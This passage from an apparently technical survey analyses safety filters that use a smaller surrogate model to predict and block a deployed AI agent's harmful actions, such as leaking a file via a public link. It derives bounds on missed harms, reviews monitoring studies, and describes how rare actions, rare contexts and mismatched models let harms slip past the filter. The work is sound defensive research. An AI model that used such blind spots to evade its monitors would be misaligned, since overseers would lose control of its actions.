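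*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) extended the method to simulated robots. The proof has the same gap about averages, but its condition implies a distance of at most ε/(2n), so the theorem holds. In the simplest navigation task, the paper's three versions averaged between 9,354 and 13,937 violations, compared with 24,996 for a version of DreamerV3 that learned to avoid violations without a shield. They also earned slightly less reward. All three added safety penalties to the task policy's training because the plain shield and the task policy tended to conflict, so the shield alone does not explain the reduction in violations.

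### What the numbers require

With a horizon of n = 20, an error allowance of ε = 0.05 and a failure chance of δ = 0.01, the per-step distance must be at most 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The number of rollouts must be at least 800 · ln(200), which rounds up to 4,239.

More computing can solve the sampling problem. The 4,239 rollouts contain about 85,000 predicted steps. Montgomery and colleagues measured 0.10 seconds for a predicted tool reply, and at that speed the steps would take about 2.4 hours in sequence, or less if the rollouts run in parallel. The mismatch is much harder to reduce, and it could still make the estimate wrong by 0.025 even with a million rollouts.

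For environments with few states, the 2023 paper also gives a formula for how often an agent must try each action to learn the transition probabilities by counting. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next states, the formula requires about 83 million tries of each action in each state to reach a distance of 0.00125 at δ = 0.01. A sharper inequality would reduce this to a few million, but halving the distance would still require four times as much data.

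The gap is even wider for language models. The two models in Ji and colleagues' test had a match rate of 14.7 percent. If both always chose their most likely tool call, the average distance between them would be 0.853, nearly 700 times too large.

With the Atari shield's settings of ε = 0.09 and a horizon of 30, the distance must be at most 0.0015 in every state. Training DreamerV3 reduces an upper bound on this distance but does not certify any value. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption quite strong and suggest that it may only need to hold in states relevant to safety. The theorem also does not cover the networks that estimate costs beyond step 15. The game results are therefore evidence that the shield helps, but they do not show that its guarantee held.

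### Linear and square-root growth

If each token is a step, an answer can have thousands of steps, and a bound that grows in proportion to n soon exceeds 1. A different measure of mismatch can grow more slowly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions P and Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

It has a useful property called the chain rule: the divergence between two distributions over whole runs is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. Pinsker's inequality then converts divergence to distance, since total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). If the divergence is at most κ at every step, the divergence over n steps is at most nκ, and therefore

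|p − q| ≤ √(nκ/2).

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, include both the linear and the square-root bound in their Lemma 3.2. The lemma limits how far two policies' distributions over partial texts can drift apart. A violation is a property of the text, so the lemma applies directly to a filter for a model that only writes. The table uses their example values, a distance of 0.005 and a divergence of 0.0001 per token:

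| Tokens | Linear bound | Square-root bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0.45 |

The chain rule also improves the 2024 shielding theorem, which requires a divergence of at most ε²/(2n²) per step because it converts each step's divergence to a distance before adding. Adding the divergences first and converting the sum once raises the limit to ε²/(2n) per step. With n = 20 and ε = 0.05, the limit rises from about 0.000003 to 0.00006, a factor of 20.

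The square-root bound works best when the two models differ by small proportions across many likely tokens. Li and colleagues note that Pinsker's inequality is loose when the difference is concentrated on a few tokens, as it is with a rare harmful action. In the two-state system with a distance of 0.00125, the divergence of the surrogate from the real system is also about 0.00125. Over 20 steps the square-root bound is 0.11, more than four times the linear bound. The divergence of the real system from the surrogate is infinite, because the real system does something to which the surrogate assigns zero probability. The square-root and linear bounds are both valid, so a designer can use whichever is smaller.

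Li and colleagues study reinforcement learning in which one copy of a language model writes the training texts while another copy learns from them. The learner improves an approximate objective, and the paper bounds the gap between the change in average reward that this objective predicts and the actual change. The paper's best-known figures are for texts of 4,096 tokens, where the new bound is 4.1 and the classical one is 1,677. Neither figure bounds the probability of a violation. Even as a bound on reward, 4.1 is large, because rewards in the paper lie between 0 and 1.

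Predicting with the deployed model's own weights may not eliminate policy error, because different serving software rounds numbers differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its subnetworks for each token, a small rounding difference can change which subnetworks run. Li and colleagues give an example in which the same token has a probability of 0.9 in one copy of the model and about 0.001 in the other.

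### A small average can hide a large error

The basic bound sums expected distances, so a small average distance can be enough. But the average must be over runs that start from the state in which the filter is deciding, and developers are more likely to have an average over whole sessions.

Suppose the workspace folder already has a public link in one session out of 1,000, and the small model is completely wrong about the next step in that situation but perfect everywhere else. The expected distance, added up over a session, is 0.001, so a prediction made at the start of a session is nearly exact. But once the assistant is working in the public folder, the prediction can be wrong by as much as 1.

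Li and colleagues prove a general version of this in Proposition 3.10. No function of the expected divergence over a whole text can bound the largest divergence at a single token. In their proof, one context occurs with probability p and has a divergence of 1, while all others have a divergence of 0. The expected total is p, which can be arbitrarily small, but the largest divergence remains 1.

They respond by checking every token and excluding any text in which even one token exceeds the limit. If nearly all texts pass, that is evidence the limit holds everywhere, but a context that occurs once in a million texts will probably not appear in the sample. A user can also make a rare context common by asking for it repeatedly.

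### Rare harms

Suppose the small model predicts a leak in 1 of 10,000 runs and the additive bound is 0.025. The true probability could be as high as 0.0251, which is 251 times the prediction. If the company tolerates one leak in 1,000 sessions, it can't use this bound to distinguish an acceptable action from a dangerous one.

Total variation distance is insensitive to rare events because it weights each action by its probability. Let r be the deployed policy's probability for an action divided by the surrogate's. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the distance is half the average of |r − 1| over actions drawn from the surrogate. An action with a probability of 0.001 under the deployed policy and 0.00001 under the surrogate has r = 100 but adds less than 0.0005 to the distance.

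A bound on the ratio itself protects small probabilities much better. Suppose that at every step, each possible outcome is at most R times as likely in the deployed system as in the surrogate. Multiplying over n steps shows that any complete run is at most Rⁿ times as likely. Adding up the runs that contain a violation gives

p ≤ Rⁿ · q.

With R = 1.05 and n = 20, the factor is 2.65, so if the predicted probability is 0.0001, the true probability is at most 0.000265. The additive bound is far weaker under similar assumptions. If every ratio lies between 0.95 and 1.05, Yang and colleagues' result limits the per-step distance to 0.025, which gives an additive bound of 0.5 over 20 steps.

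The exact value of q is unknown, but an upper limit on it is enough to bound p. If none of 4,239 rollouts contains a violation, q is below 0.0011 with 99 percent confidence, so p is below 0.0029. The bound is useful only for short horizons because the factor 1.05ⁿ grows exponentially, reaching about 17,000 at 200 steps.

The ratio bound fails if the deployed policy does something the surrogate never does. Suppose the assistant schedules a background job that publishes the folder in 0.1 percent of cases, and the small model gives this command a probability of zero. The ratio is then infinite, so the bound puts no limit on the violations the filter can miss. The filter will not detect this violation, however many rollouts it samples from the small model.

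Language models normally give every token some probability, but common sampling methods remove the unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens up to a total probability of p. A filter that uses either method to sample its rollouts may remove the rare actions it needs to find. Yang and colleagues turned both off in their experiments to keep the ratios finite, but a finite ratio of a billion is still too large to be useful.

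A designer can combine the two kinds of bound. Let η be the probability that the deployed system takes at least one step within the horizon whose ratio exceeds R. The ratio bound covers all other runs, so

p ≤ Rⁿ · q + η.

If η is 0.002, the limit in the example rises from 0.000265 to about 0.0023. Someone has to estimate η from the deployed policy's behaviour, because the surrogate's rollouts can't reveal it.

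### Many decisions in one session

Even a 0.001 chance of letting a violation through at each decision adds up over a long session. Over 500 independent decisions, the chance of at least one miss is about 39 percent.

The decisions of a real filter are not independent, because the same surrogate makes all the predictions. If one blind spot causes every miss, most sessions may have no misses and a few may have many. The chance of at least one miss in a session could then be as low as 0.1 percent. Without knowing how the misses are related, a designer can only be sure that this chance is no higher than the sum of the individual chances, which here is 50 percent.

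Sampling errors also accumulate, but they are easier to control. With δ = 0.01 at each check, the probability that at least one of 500 estimates falls outside its margin could be 0.99 or more. Keeping that probability below 1 percent for the whole session requires lowering δ to 0.00002, which raises the number of rollouts only from 4,239 to 9,211. Mismatch is much harder to control. If the whole session may have a 1 percent risk, each decision can contribute only 0.00002. With a 20-step horizon, that requires a per-step distance of at most one in a million, with no allowance for sampling error or for risk that the surrogate correctly predicts.

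Limiting risk one decision at a time can fail even when the model is perfect. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small example. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model with known states, actions and transition probabilities.) An agent passes three points in turn. The last has an unavoidable 10 percent chance of failure, and at each of the other two the agent can choose an action that adds a 10 percent chance. The total is 19 percent with one risky action and 27.1 percent with both. If the limit is 20 percent, the shield can allow the risky action at the middle point only if the agent didn't take the one at the first point, and a shield that uses only the current state can't check that.

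Heck and colleagues prove that even with a memory of the past, no shield can both keep every policy within a limit on the probability of failure and leave every acceptable policy alone. In their example, a coin toss sends the agent to room A or room B, each of which has one safe action and one that causes certain failure. The limit is 50 percent, so a policy that fails in only one room is acceptable, but a policy that fails in both is not. When the agent proposes the fatal action in room A, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in room B. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the acceptable policy that fails only in room A. If it allows the action, it must block the fatal action in room B to keep a policy that fails in both rooms within the limit, which interferes with the acceptable policy that fails only in room B. Predicting what the policy would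 do in the other room would solve this problem, but that requires a surrogate policy and so brings back policy mismatch.

Their practical solution gives the agent somewhat less freedom. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, then checks the other choices the agent proposed in recorded sessions. It adds a choice, together with the history that led to it, only if the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the overall limit. The shield must add choices between sessions, because adding them during a session can let an unsafe policy through.

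In a simulated drone-delivery task, an agent that ignored safety failed with probability 0.24. With the allowed risk set at 0.2, a shield that judged each state separately allowed every action and left the risk at 0.24. A shield built from recorded sessions lowered the risk to 0.2 and allowed 66 percent of the agent's choices. A classical shield, which permits only the safest actions, removed the risk but allowed only 21 percent.

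These guarantees hold for any policy, but they assume that the model of the environment is exact. The basic bound covers the case where it isn't. The agent and the shield act as a single policy that is the same in the model and in reality, so the only error comes from the model of the environment. If this error is at most d per step, a shield that keeps the risk below ν in the model keeps it below ν + N·d over a real session of N steps. With 500 steps and an error of 0.0001, the extra risk is at most 5 percentage points.

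Other recent shields don't require a complete model, but they still depend on the accuracy of learned estimates. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes the designer knows which transitions are possible and estimates their probabilities during training. *ProSh* (2025) adds a measure of risk to the state. Its guarantee covers deterministic environments and depends on how accurately a learned network, the backup critic, predicts the backup policy's risk.

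*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of decisions by using a shield that estimates whether an entire multi-step manoeuvre, called an option, will finish safely. In simulated city navigation, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checked single steps, and task performance was similar. Grouping 500 steps into 50 manoeuvres would reduce the sum of the miss chances from 50 to 5 percent, but only if judging a whole manoeuvre were as reliable as judging one step.

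## Measuring and correcting the mismatch between two policies

The bounds on missed violations depend on the distance between the deployed policy and the surrogate at each step. Engineers who run language models already collect this kind of measurement when they use speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a large model check every token that a small model proposes. The share of tokens that pass is exactly one minus the total variation distance between the two models.

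### Why the acceptance rate measures distance

A language model normally runs once for every token it writes. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) introduced a faster procedure with two models. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, and the large target model then calculates, in a single run, the probability it would have given each one. This saves time because a run that checks several tokens takes little longer than a run that writes one. For a filter, the target model corresponds to the deployed policy π and the draft model to the surrogate π̂.

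The procedure goes through the drafted tokens in order and accepts token x with probability min(1, π(x)/π̂(x)). At the first rejection it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement, choosing x with probability proportional to max(0, π(x) − π̂(x)). If it accepts every token, it samples one more from the target.

The draft model proposes x with probability π̂(x), so the probability that it proposes x and the token passes is

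π̂(x) · min(1, π(x)/π̂(x)) = min(π(x), π̂(x)).

Adding this up over all tokens gives the acceptance rate α. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the gap between them, and each distribution sums to 1, so

α = Σ min(π(x), π̂(x)) = ½ · (1 + 1 − Σ |π(x) − π̂(x)|) = 1 − d,

where d is the total variation distance.

The finished text has exactly the target's distribution. In the payroll example, the deployed policy creates a public link with probability 0.08 and the small model with probability 0.02. In 100 typical drafts, the small model proposes the link twice, and the procedure accepts both. It proposes internal sharing 98 times, and the procedure rejects 6 of these and replaces each with a public link. The total is 8 links in 100, which matches the deployed policy's rate.

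A filter that kept the accepted tokens and skipped the replacements would lose this property. Tian (2026) points out in *REAL Loss* that accepted tokens alone follow neither model's distribution. In the example, 94 proposals pass and 2 of them are public links, which gives a risk of 2.1 percent, hardly better than the small model's 2 percent.

### Measured distances between two models

In *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, Meng (2026) measured acceptance of drafted tokens along complete solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The target was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. One draft model was the 1.5-billion-parameter version from the same family, and the other was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, from a different family. The experiments covered about 1.78 million rounds, with five tokens drafted in each.

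On the first 100 problems, Meng also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. The results are for the same-family pair:

| Temperature | Acceptance rate | Draft token is the target's top choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.927 | 0.917 |
| 0.6 | 0.922 | 0.886 |
| 0.9 | 0.915 | 0.836 |

The acceptance rate hardly changes, but agreement with the target's top choice drops by 8 percentage points. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 51% and 49%, and the other gives them 49% and 51%, their top choices never agree, even though the distance between the models is only 0.02. Match rates, such as those for predicted tool calls, can therefore greatly exaggerate the distance between two policies that sample their actions.

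The average also hides large differences between kinds of token. Numbers and mathematical operators had acceptance rates of at least 0.93 with either draft model. For words such as "wait", "however" and "check", which a reasoning model uses when it stops to reconsider, the acceptance rate across all 500 problems was 0.788 with the same-family draft and 0.444 with the cross-family one, so the distances were 0.21 and 0.56. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, similarly found that, with other draft models, rejections tend to come where the target is less certain of the next token. Neither paper measured harm, but if an agent's harmful turns also happen when it is undecided, an average distance will understate the mismatch where a filter most needs to be accurate.

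### Does the distance grow along the text?

In *Test-Time Speculation*, Kumar, Sanghavi and Das (2026) report that the performance of draft models trained specially for the task declines steeply as the text gets longer. On MATH-500, the average number of tokens per round fell from 3.7 in the first 10,000 tokens to 1.5 in the last 10,000. With EAGLE-3, a widely used draft model, the average fell to 1.1 after about 20,000 tokens, so the method saved almost no time. They attribute the decline to training on short texts, typically under 2,000 tokens. In one pair of models, the target's predictions became more certain as the text went on, but by 12,000 tokens the draft gave the target's most likely token a probability of about 1 in 600.

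Meng's draft models were ordinary language models without this training, and their acceptance rates did not decline. With random sampling, the rate was slightly higher in the second half of a solution than in the first, by 0.010 for the same-family draft and 0.030 for the cross-family one. This is partly because later text contains more numbers and operators, which are easier to predict. Meng excluded solutions that ran to about 16,000 tokens, because the model had usually got stuck checking its own work repeatedly, which a draft predicts too easily. Few of the remaining solutions were very long (only 11 were still running at 12,000 tokens), and all of them were mathematics.

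The two results are compatible, because removing the short training texts should remove the decline they cause. But Meng did not test a specially trained draft under the same conditions, so this explanation still lacks a direct comparison. A designer who trains a surrogate on short sessions should test it on long ones before relying on it in long sessions.

Even when the curve is flat, a long forecast can be less accurate than a short one. In speculative decoding, each round starts from text that the target has already corrected, but a filter's rollout continues from the surrogate's own earlier tokens. Its errors therefore accumulate even if the distance at each token stays constant, which is why predicted chains of commands can go wrong within a few steps.

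### From token distance to risk

An acceptance rate of 0.922 means a distance of 0.078 per token. The linear bound multiplies this distance by the number of tokens, so it reaches 0.94 after 12 tokens and exceeds 1 after 13. A single shell command can be longer than 13 tokens. For this bound to stay within 5 percent over 100 tokens, the acceptance rate would have to be 0.9995, which is a distance of 0.0005, or 1/156 of the measured distance.

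The filter may still work when the bound is useless, because the distance also counts harmless differences in wording. If the deployed assistant always writes a folder's full path and the small model always writes the short form, the distance between their commands is 1, its maximum, even though the commands do the same thing.

Such habits are strong and consistent. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise which language model had written a response. They were right 88.3 to 99.8 percent of the time, even on types of text not seen in training. If two models each wrote half of the responses and a classifier can tell them apart with accuracy A, the distance between the models' complete responses is at least 2A − 1. An accuracy of 90 percent would therefore imply a distance of at least 0.8, even if neither model ever wrote anything harmful.

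The designer of a safety filter only needs to know the gap between the deployed policy's violation probability and the surrogate's. Grouping all continuations into "harmful" and "harmless" removes differences in wording, and the distance between the two models' grouped distributions equals this gap. The designer can estimate it by having both models continue the same text and comparing how often their continuations are harmful.

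### Counting missed harms

The tester takes recorded sessions of the deployed policy and cuts each one just before an action the filter would check. The deployed policy then continues from that point in a sandbox, over the same horizon the filter uses. The surrogate generates its continuations from the same point with the filter's usual settings. One judge labels all the continuations without knowing which model produced them.

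A harmful case is a starting point from which the deployed model went on to cause harm. It counts as a miss if the filter, using the surrogate's rollouts, would have allowed the action. With no misses in 300 harmful cases, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below about 1 percent, because a filter with a 1 percent miss rate would have no misses in 300 cases only 4.9 percent of the time.

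| Harmful cases | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate (95 percent confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Collecting the harmful cases takes the most work. If 2 percent of the deployed model's continuations are harmful, finding 300 cases takes about 15,000 runs, and if the rate is 1 in 1,000, it takes about 300,000. The tester needs to run the surrogate only on the harmful cases and on a sample of harmless ones, which shows how often the filter would raise false alarms. Choosing risky requests finds harms faster, but the miss rate then applies only to that mixture of requests. Drawing 300 harmful continuations from one starting point does not help, because they all test the same forecast.

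In this example, harm would follow in 2 percent of checks, and the filter would miss at most 1 percent of those, or 0.02 percent of all checks. Over a session of 500 checks, the chance of at least one miss is then at most 10 percent, if the harm rate is known and the test cases resemble real use.

Some misses would occur even if the surrogate matched the deployed policy exactly. A gate set at 5 percent correctly passes an action with a true risk of 3 percent, and about 3 in 100 of those actions will still end in harm. The tester can separate this tolerated risk from the effect of mismatch by repeating the test with fresh continuations from the deployed model instead of the surrogate. For example, suppose that from a given starting point the deployed policy's violation probability is 0.08, the surrogate's is 0.02, and the filter draws 200 rollouts. With rollouts from the deployed model, the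 filter would pass the action about 4 percent of the time because of chance variation. With the surrogate's rollouts, it would pass the action about 99 percent of the time, and nearly all of the difference is due to mismatch.

Comparing overall harm rates is not enough to measure the mismatch, because the surrogate and the deployed model could each cause harm in 2 percent of sessions but in entirely different ones. The surrogate would then predict none of the deployed model's harms.

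The judge can also distort the result. If true harm occurs in 1 in 1,000 continuations and the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, about ten of every eleven flagged cases will be harmless, so people need to check flagged cases before counting them. A harm that the judge misses in both models' continuations looks like agreement, and only a human review of unflagged cases would reveal it.

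### How well can one model predict another's harms?

The safeguard that Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues built from draft models relies on small models to predict what a large model would say. *HarmProfile* (2026) gives reason to expect this to work only in part. It collected more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 leading language models in 13 families and sorted them into 57 kinds of harm. Each model had its own profile, and the outputs became more severe and more varied as capability increased. A small surrogate may therefore never produce some of the harmful outputs that a larger model can. This is an inference from the outputs, since the study did not test whether one model can predict another.

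*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested predictions of how often a model behaves in a certain way across a set of questions. Given records of a model's past behaviour, an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, made predictions that correlated with the measured rates at 0.28. That accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation, which is far too little for a safety filter. The model itself, given the same records, reached only 0.19. Models also did no better with their own records than with another model's, so the useful information came from the records and not from self-knowledge. Running the real model on similar but newly invented scenarios predicted the rates even less well, at 0.14, although it reached 0.56 for misconduct by agents. The weak overall result from similar scenarios is a good reason to compare two models from identical starting points.

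An earlier study, *Looking Inward* (2024), did find that models have an advantage in predicting themselves. It trained models such as Llama 70B to predict their own behaviour and trained others, such as GPT-4o, to predict those models from the same kind of data. Self-prediction was more accurate for every model tested. The earlier study trained its predictors for the task, while the later one simply asked them. In both studies, models predicted other models imperfectly.

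A monitor can anticipate harm without imitating the deployed model. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), GPT-5-mini wrote the agent runs, and other models read them up to just before the first openly harmful step and predicted whether harm would follow. Among open models of the same family, larger ones generally did better. Monitors consistently did worse when they reasoned before answering, and probes did worse than prompted models. The differences between monitors shrank as they saw more of the run, so small monitors are at their greatest disadvantage early on, when a warning would be most useful.

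A monitor trained on one collection of responses can also score well on similar responses but much worse on different ones. A language classifier described in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) learned to label reasoning texts as safe or unsafe. It scored 0.834 on held-out texts of the same kind, but only 0.448 on the competition's test set, where the texts differed. A simple rule, which labeled a text unsafe if the request was harmful and the text contained no refusal, scored 0.640 on that set. The experiment didn't isolate a change of model, so it is only indirect evidence about monitors trained on another model's responses.

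### Checking the surrogate's drafts with the deployed model

A filter can eliminate policy error by generating its rollouts with speculative decoding. The small model drafts each continuation and the deployed model accepts or replaces the tokens, so each rollout is a sample from the deployed policy.

With γ drafted tokens per round, the probability that at least k of them pass is αᵏ if acceptance is equally likely at every token. Each round also yields one replacement or extra token, so the expected number of tokens per round is

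1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α).

For α = 0.922 and γ = 5, this is 4.94, and Meng measured 4.97. The small difference is unsurprising because acceptance at one token depends on the tokens before it, and Tian shows that multiplying average rates ignores this dependence.

The deployed model therefore runs about 20 times for a 100-token rollout instead of 100 times. If a step of the small model takes a fifth as long as a run of the large one, each round takes as long as two large runs, and generation is about 2.5 times faster. However, the total arithmetic increases, because the large model processes six positions per round to produce 4.94 tokens and the small model adds its own computation. If the small model needs a fifth of the arithmetic per token, the total is about 42 percent higher than in ordinary generation.

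Speculative decoding is fast when the hardware has spare computing capacity, but a filter that generates thousands of rollouts in parallel can use up that capacity, and the extra arithmetic may then cancel out the saving. Zhou and colleagues found that the value of extra accepted tokens depends on how many requests the system handles at once. A poor draft can be slower than no draft. Meng's cross-family pair gained about 3.7 tokens per round but produced 24.3 tokens per second, compared with 46.3 for the large model alone. Kumar, Dao and May (2026), in *Speculative Speculative Decoding*, save more time by having the small model prepare its next draft on separate hardware while the large model checks the last one. This was on average 30 percent faster than the strongest existing versions, and the samples remained exact.

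Some systems gain speed by accepting tokens that the strict rule would reject, but they lose exactness. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) found that relaxed rules often made answers longer or less accurate. Accuracy fell in 10 of 50 comparisons when the drafts were small standalone models. With two specially built drafts, it fell in 18 of 25 comparisons for one and 24 of 25 for the other. The sampling settings, such as top-p, must also match those of the deployed system.

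Speculative decoding corrects only the policy's own outputs. A model of the environment still predicts the file system's responses, and the filter cannot compare these predictions with the real responses before it decides.

### Reweighting the surrogate's rollouts

Importance sampling needs fewer runs of the deployed model. The small model writes a complete rollout by itself, and the deployed model then scores all its tokens in one run. The filter gives each rollout the weight

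w = ∏ₜ π(xₜ) / π̂(xₜ),

the product over the policy's tokens of the two models' probability ratios. Adding up the weights of the harmful rollouts and dividing by the total number of rollouts gives an estimate of the deployed policy's violation probability. In the payroll example, a rollout with a public link has a weight of 0.08/0.02 = 4, so the surrogate's 2 percent becomes the correct 8 percent. If the predicted environment is accurate, the estimate is right on average, as long as the surrogate can produce everything the deployed policy can.

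The difficulty is variance. *RL-PLUS* (2025) includes a proof that the variance of the weight equals the chi-square divergence

χ² = Σ (π(x) − π̂(x))² / π̂(x).

Since the average weight is 1, the average squared weight, called the second moment, is 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-square divergence. Over a whole rollout, the second moments of the tokens multiply. If each token has a χ² of 0.1, the second moment over 100 tokens is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that results are guaranteed to be accurate when the number of samples is much larger than the second moment.

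*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², to describe the problem. This is the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. Dividing 4,239 rollouts, the number from the earlier error calculation, by 13,800 gives about 0.3. The effective sample size can't be below 1, so in practice one or two rollouts would have almost all the weight.

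Meng's acceptance rate gives a lower bound on the second moment of the weights, because the chi-square divergence is at least four times the square of the total variation distance. If that distance is 0.078 at every token, the second moment is at least 11 over 100 tokens, which would be manageable, but at least nearly 28 billion over 1,000. The true figure could be much higher, since a single action to which the surrogate assigns almost no probability can have a very large weight.

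*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a more optimistic result. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, the number of samples needed is about exp(D), where D is the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole rollouts. When two models are close, the KL divergence is about half the chi-square divergence, so the example has D ≈ 5 and needs about 150 samples. The second moment is much larger because very rare rollouts with very large weights dominate it, and a typical sample contains none of them.

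For a filter, though, the rare rollouts may be the harmful ones. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) applies the result to rare events by measuring D from the deployed policy's harmful rollouts alone to the surrogate. Even if the surrogate matched the deployed policy exactly, estimating the probability of a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 rollouts would take around 10,000 rollouts. If the surrogate causes that harm in only 1 rollout in a million, the estimate needs at least a million, however well the two models agree otherwise. A surrogate that causes harm more often than the deployed policy, but in the same ways, can need far fewer, so a designer who plans to reweight has a reason to train the surrogate to cause harm more often.

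Reinforcement learning for language models faces the same problem. *VESPO* (2026) calls plain reweighting impractical because the variance grows exponentially with length. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the full product of ratios as the theoretically correct weight but adds variance control and caps to stabilize training. A cap may be acceptable in training, where it adds some bias but makes updates steadier. In a filter, it reduces the weight of the rollouts that the deployed policy is much more likely than the surrogate to produce. If a harmful action has a probability of 0.001 under the deployed policy and 0.00001 under the surrogate, its correct weight is 100, so a cap of 2 makes the estimated risk 50 times too low.

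Using a compressed copy of the deployed model as the surrogate reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. *QaRL* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied copies that store numbers at lower precision to generate text faster. Small errors built up over long responses, the copies sometimes produced repetitive or garbled text, and the correcting weights became extreme. Ratios for unlikely tokens were especially sensitive. Raising a token's probability from 0.77 to 0.80 gives a ratio of about 1.04, while raising it from 0.02 to 0.05 gives a ratio of 2.5.

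### Training the surrogate on the deployed model's outputs

The designer can also reduce the mismatch by training the surrogate to imitate the deployed model, and better training data can make a large difference. Zhou and colleagues compared four draft models on school mathematics problems. In the published results, the fastest and slowest speedups differed by 4.60 times the target model's normal speed. The gap fell to 2.84 when the researchers ran all four models on one system, and to 1.53 after they retrained the models on the same text from the target model.

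Training the draft does not always produce gains. When Meng trained the same-family draft on 10,279 correct solutions to mathematics problems, the number of tokens per round stayed at about 5. Giving more weight to reflection words or to uncertain positions didn't help. Kumar and colleagues updated the draft while the target was generating text, using the target's probabilities as the training signal, and increased the number of tokens per round by 41 percent on average. A filter's surrogate could learn from real sessions in the same way, but each update would change it, so earlier miss-rate tests would no longer apply.

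The training objective matters more for a safety filter than for speeding up text generation. Sharma (2026), in *TVP*, notes that minimising total variation distance directly maximises acceptance but gives little correction for tokens that the draft badly underestimates. With total variation, the strength of the correction depends on the draft's probability for the token, which is 0.00001 for the harmful action above. With KL divergence, it depends on the target's probability, 0.001, so the correction is 100 times stronger. Sharma's method starts with an objective close to KL divergence and gradually moves to total variation. When used to fine-tune existing draft models, it gave 9.8 percent longer accepted drafts than standard training. A filter designer would probably do better to stay close to KL divergence, accepting more disagreement about wording in order to miss fewer rare actions.

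No training objective can teach the surrogate about harms that are missing from its data. If the assistant leaks a file in 1 session out of 1,000, then 10,000 ordinary sessions contain only about ten leaks. The designer needs to add sessions in which testers provoked the deployed model into harmful actions. The designer also needs to keep some kinds of provocation out of the training data for testing, because testing on them is the only way to tell whether the surrogate has learned to predict the deployed model's harms or has merely memorised examples.

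## Setting a margin with tubes and tightened constraints

Training never removes all of the mismatch between the surrogate and the deployed policy, so the filter needs a safety margin. Control engineers can calculate such a margin for many physical systems using robust model predictive control. In model predictive control, a controller uses a model to plan several actions ahead, applies the first one and then plans again from the new state. The robust version allows for a model that may be wrong by up to a known amount at every step.

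### From a planned path to a tube

Suppose a delivery robot drives along a corridor with a wall 50 cm to each side of its planned line. This line is the nominal path, which the robot would follow if its model were perfect. But the wheels slip and push the robot up to 1 cm sideways at each step. These pushes are the disturbance. The floor is also slightly domed, so any existing offset from the line grows by 10 percent per step.

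If the robot never corrects its course, the largest possible offset follows the rule eₖ₊₁ = 1.1 · eₖ + 1, in centimetres. Starting from zero, this gives

eₙ = 1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1ⁿ⁻¹ = (1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1.

After 20 steps the offset can be 57 cm, and the robot may have hit the wall at step 19. The first push accounts for only about 6 cm of the offset, and the rest comes from the other 19 pushes and their growth.

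Now suppose the robot measures its offset and steers back by 20 percent of it at each step. The growth factor falls from 1.1 to 0.9, and the largest offset after n steps becomes (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 cm. That is 8.8 cm after 20 steps, and it never exceeds 10 cm, because a 10 cm offset shrinks by 1 cm per step, the most a new push can add. This tendency of errors to shrink is called contraction.

The strip within 10 cm of the nominal path is called a tube. The true path stays inside it, so the planner can avoid the walls by keeping the nominal path at least 10 cm from them. This is called constraint tightening. The plan also has to leave 2 cm of sideways movement per step unused, so that the steering can correct a 10 cm offset.

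In their filter for linear systems, Wabersich and Zeilinger write the same construction in general form. The real state x and the nominal state z follow

x′ = Ax + Bu + w and z′ = Az + Bv,

where A and B are matrices that describe the system, v is the planned command and w is the disturbance. The command that takes effect is u = v + K(x − z), so the matrix K sets how strongly the system steers back. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the error e = x − z:

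e′ = (A + BK)e + w.

If K makes this error system stable, there is a set Ω that the error never leaves once inside. The planner may then use a nominal state z only if z + e is acceptable for every e in Ω. It restricts the planned commands in the same way, to leave room for the correction Ke.

The same calculation can include an error in the starting state. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, designed a filter for systems that have only noisy measurements of their state. Their bound on the estimation error has one term for the initial error, which shrinks at a fixed rate, and one for new disturbances, which levels off. In the corridor, an initial error of 5 cm would add 0.6 cm after 20 steps with a factor of 0.9, and 34 cm with a factor of 1.1.

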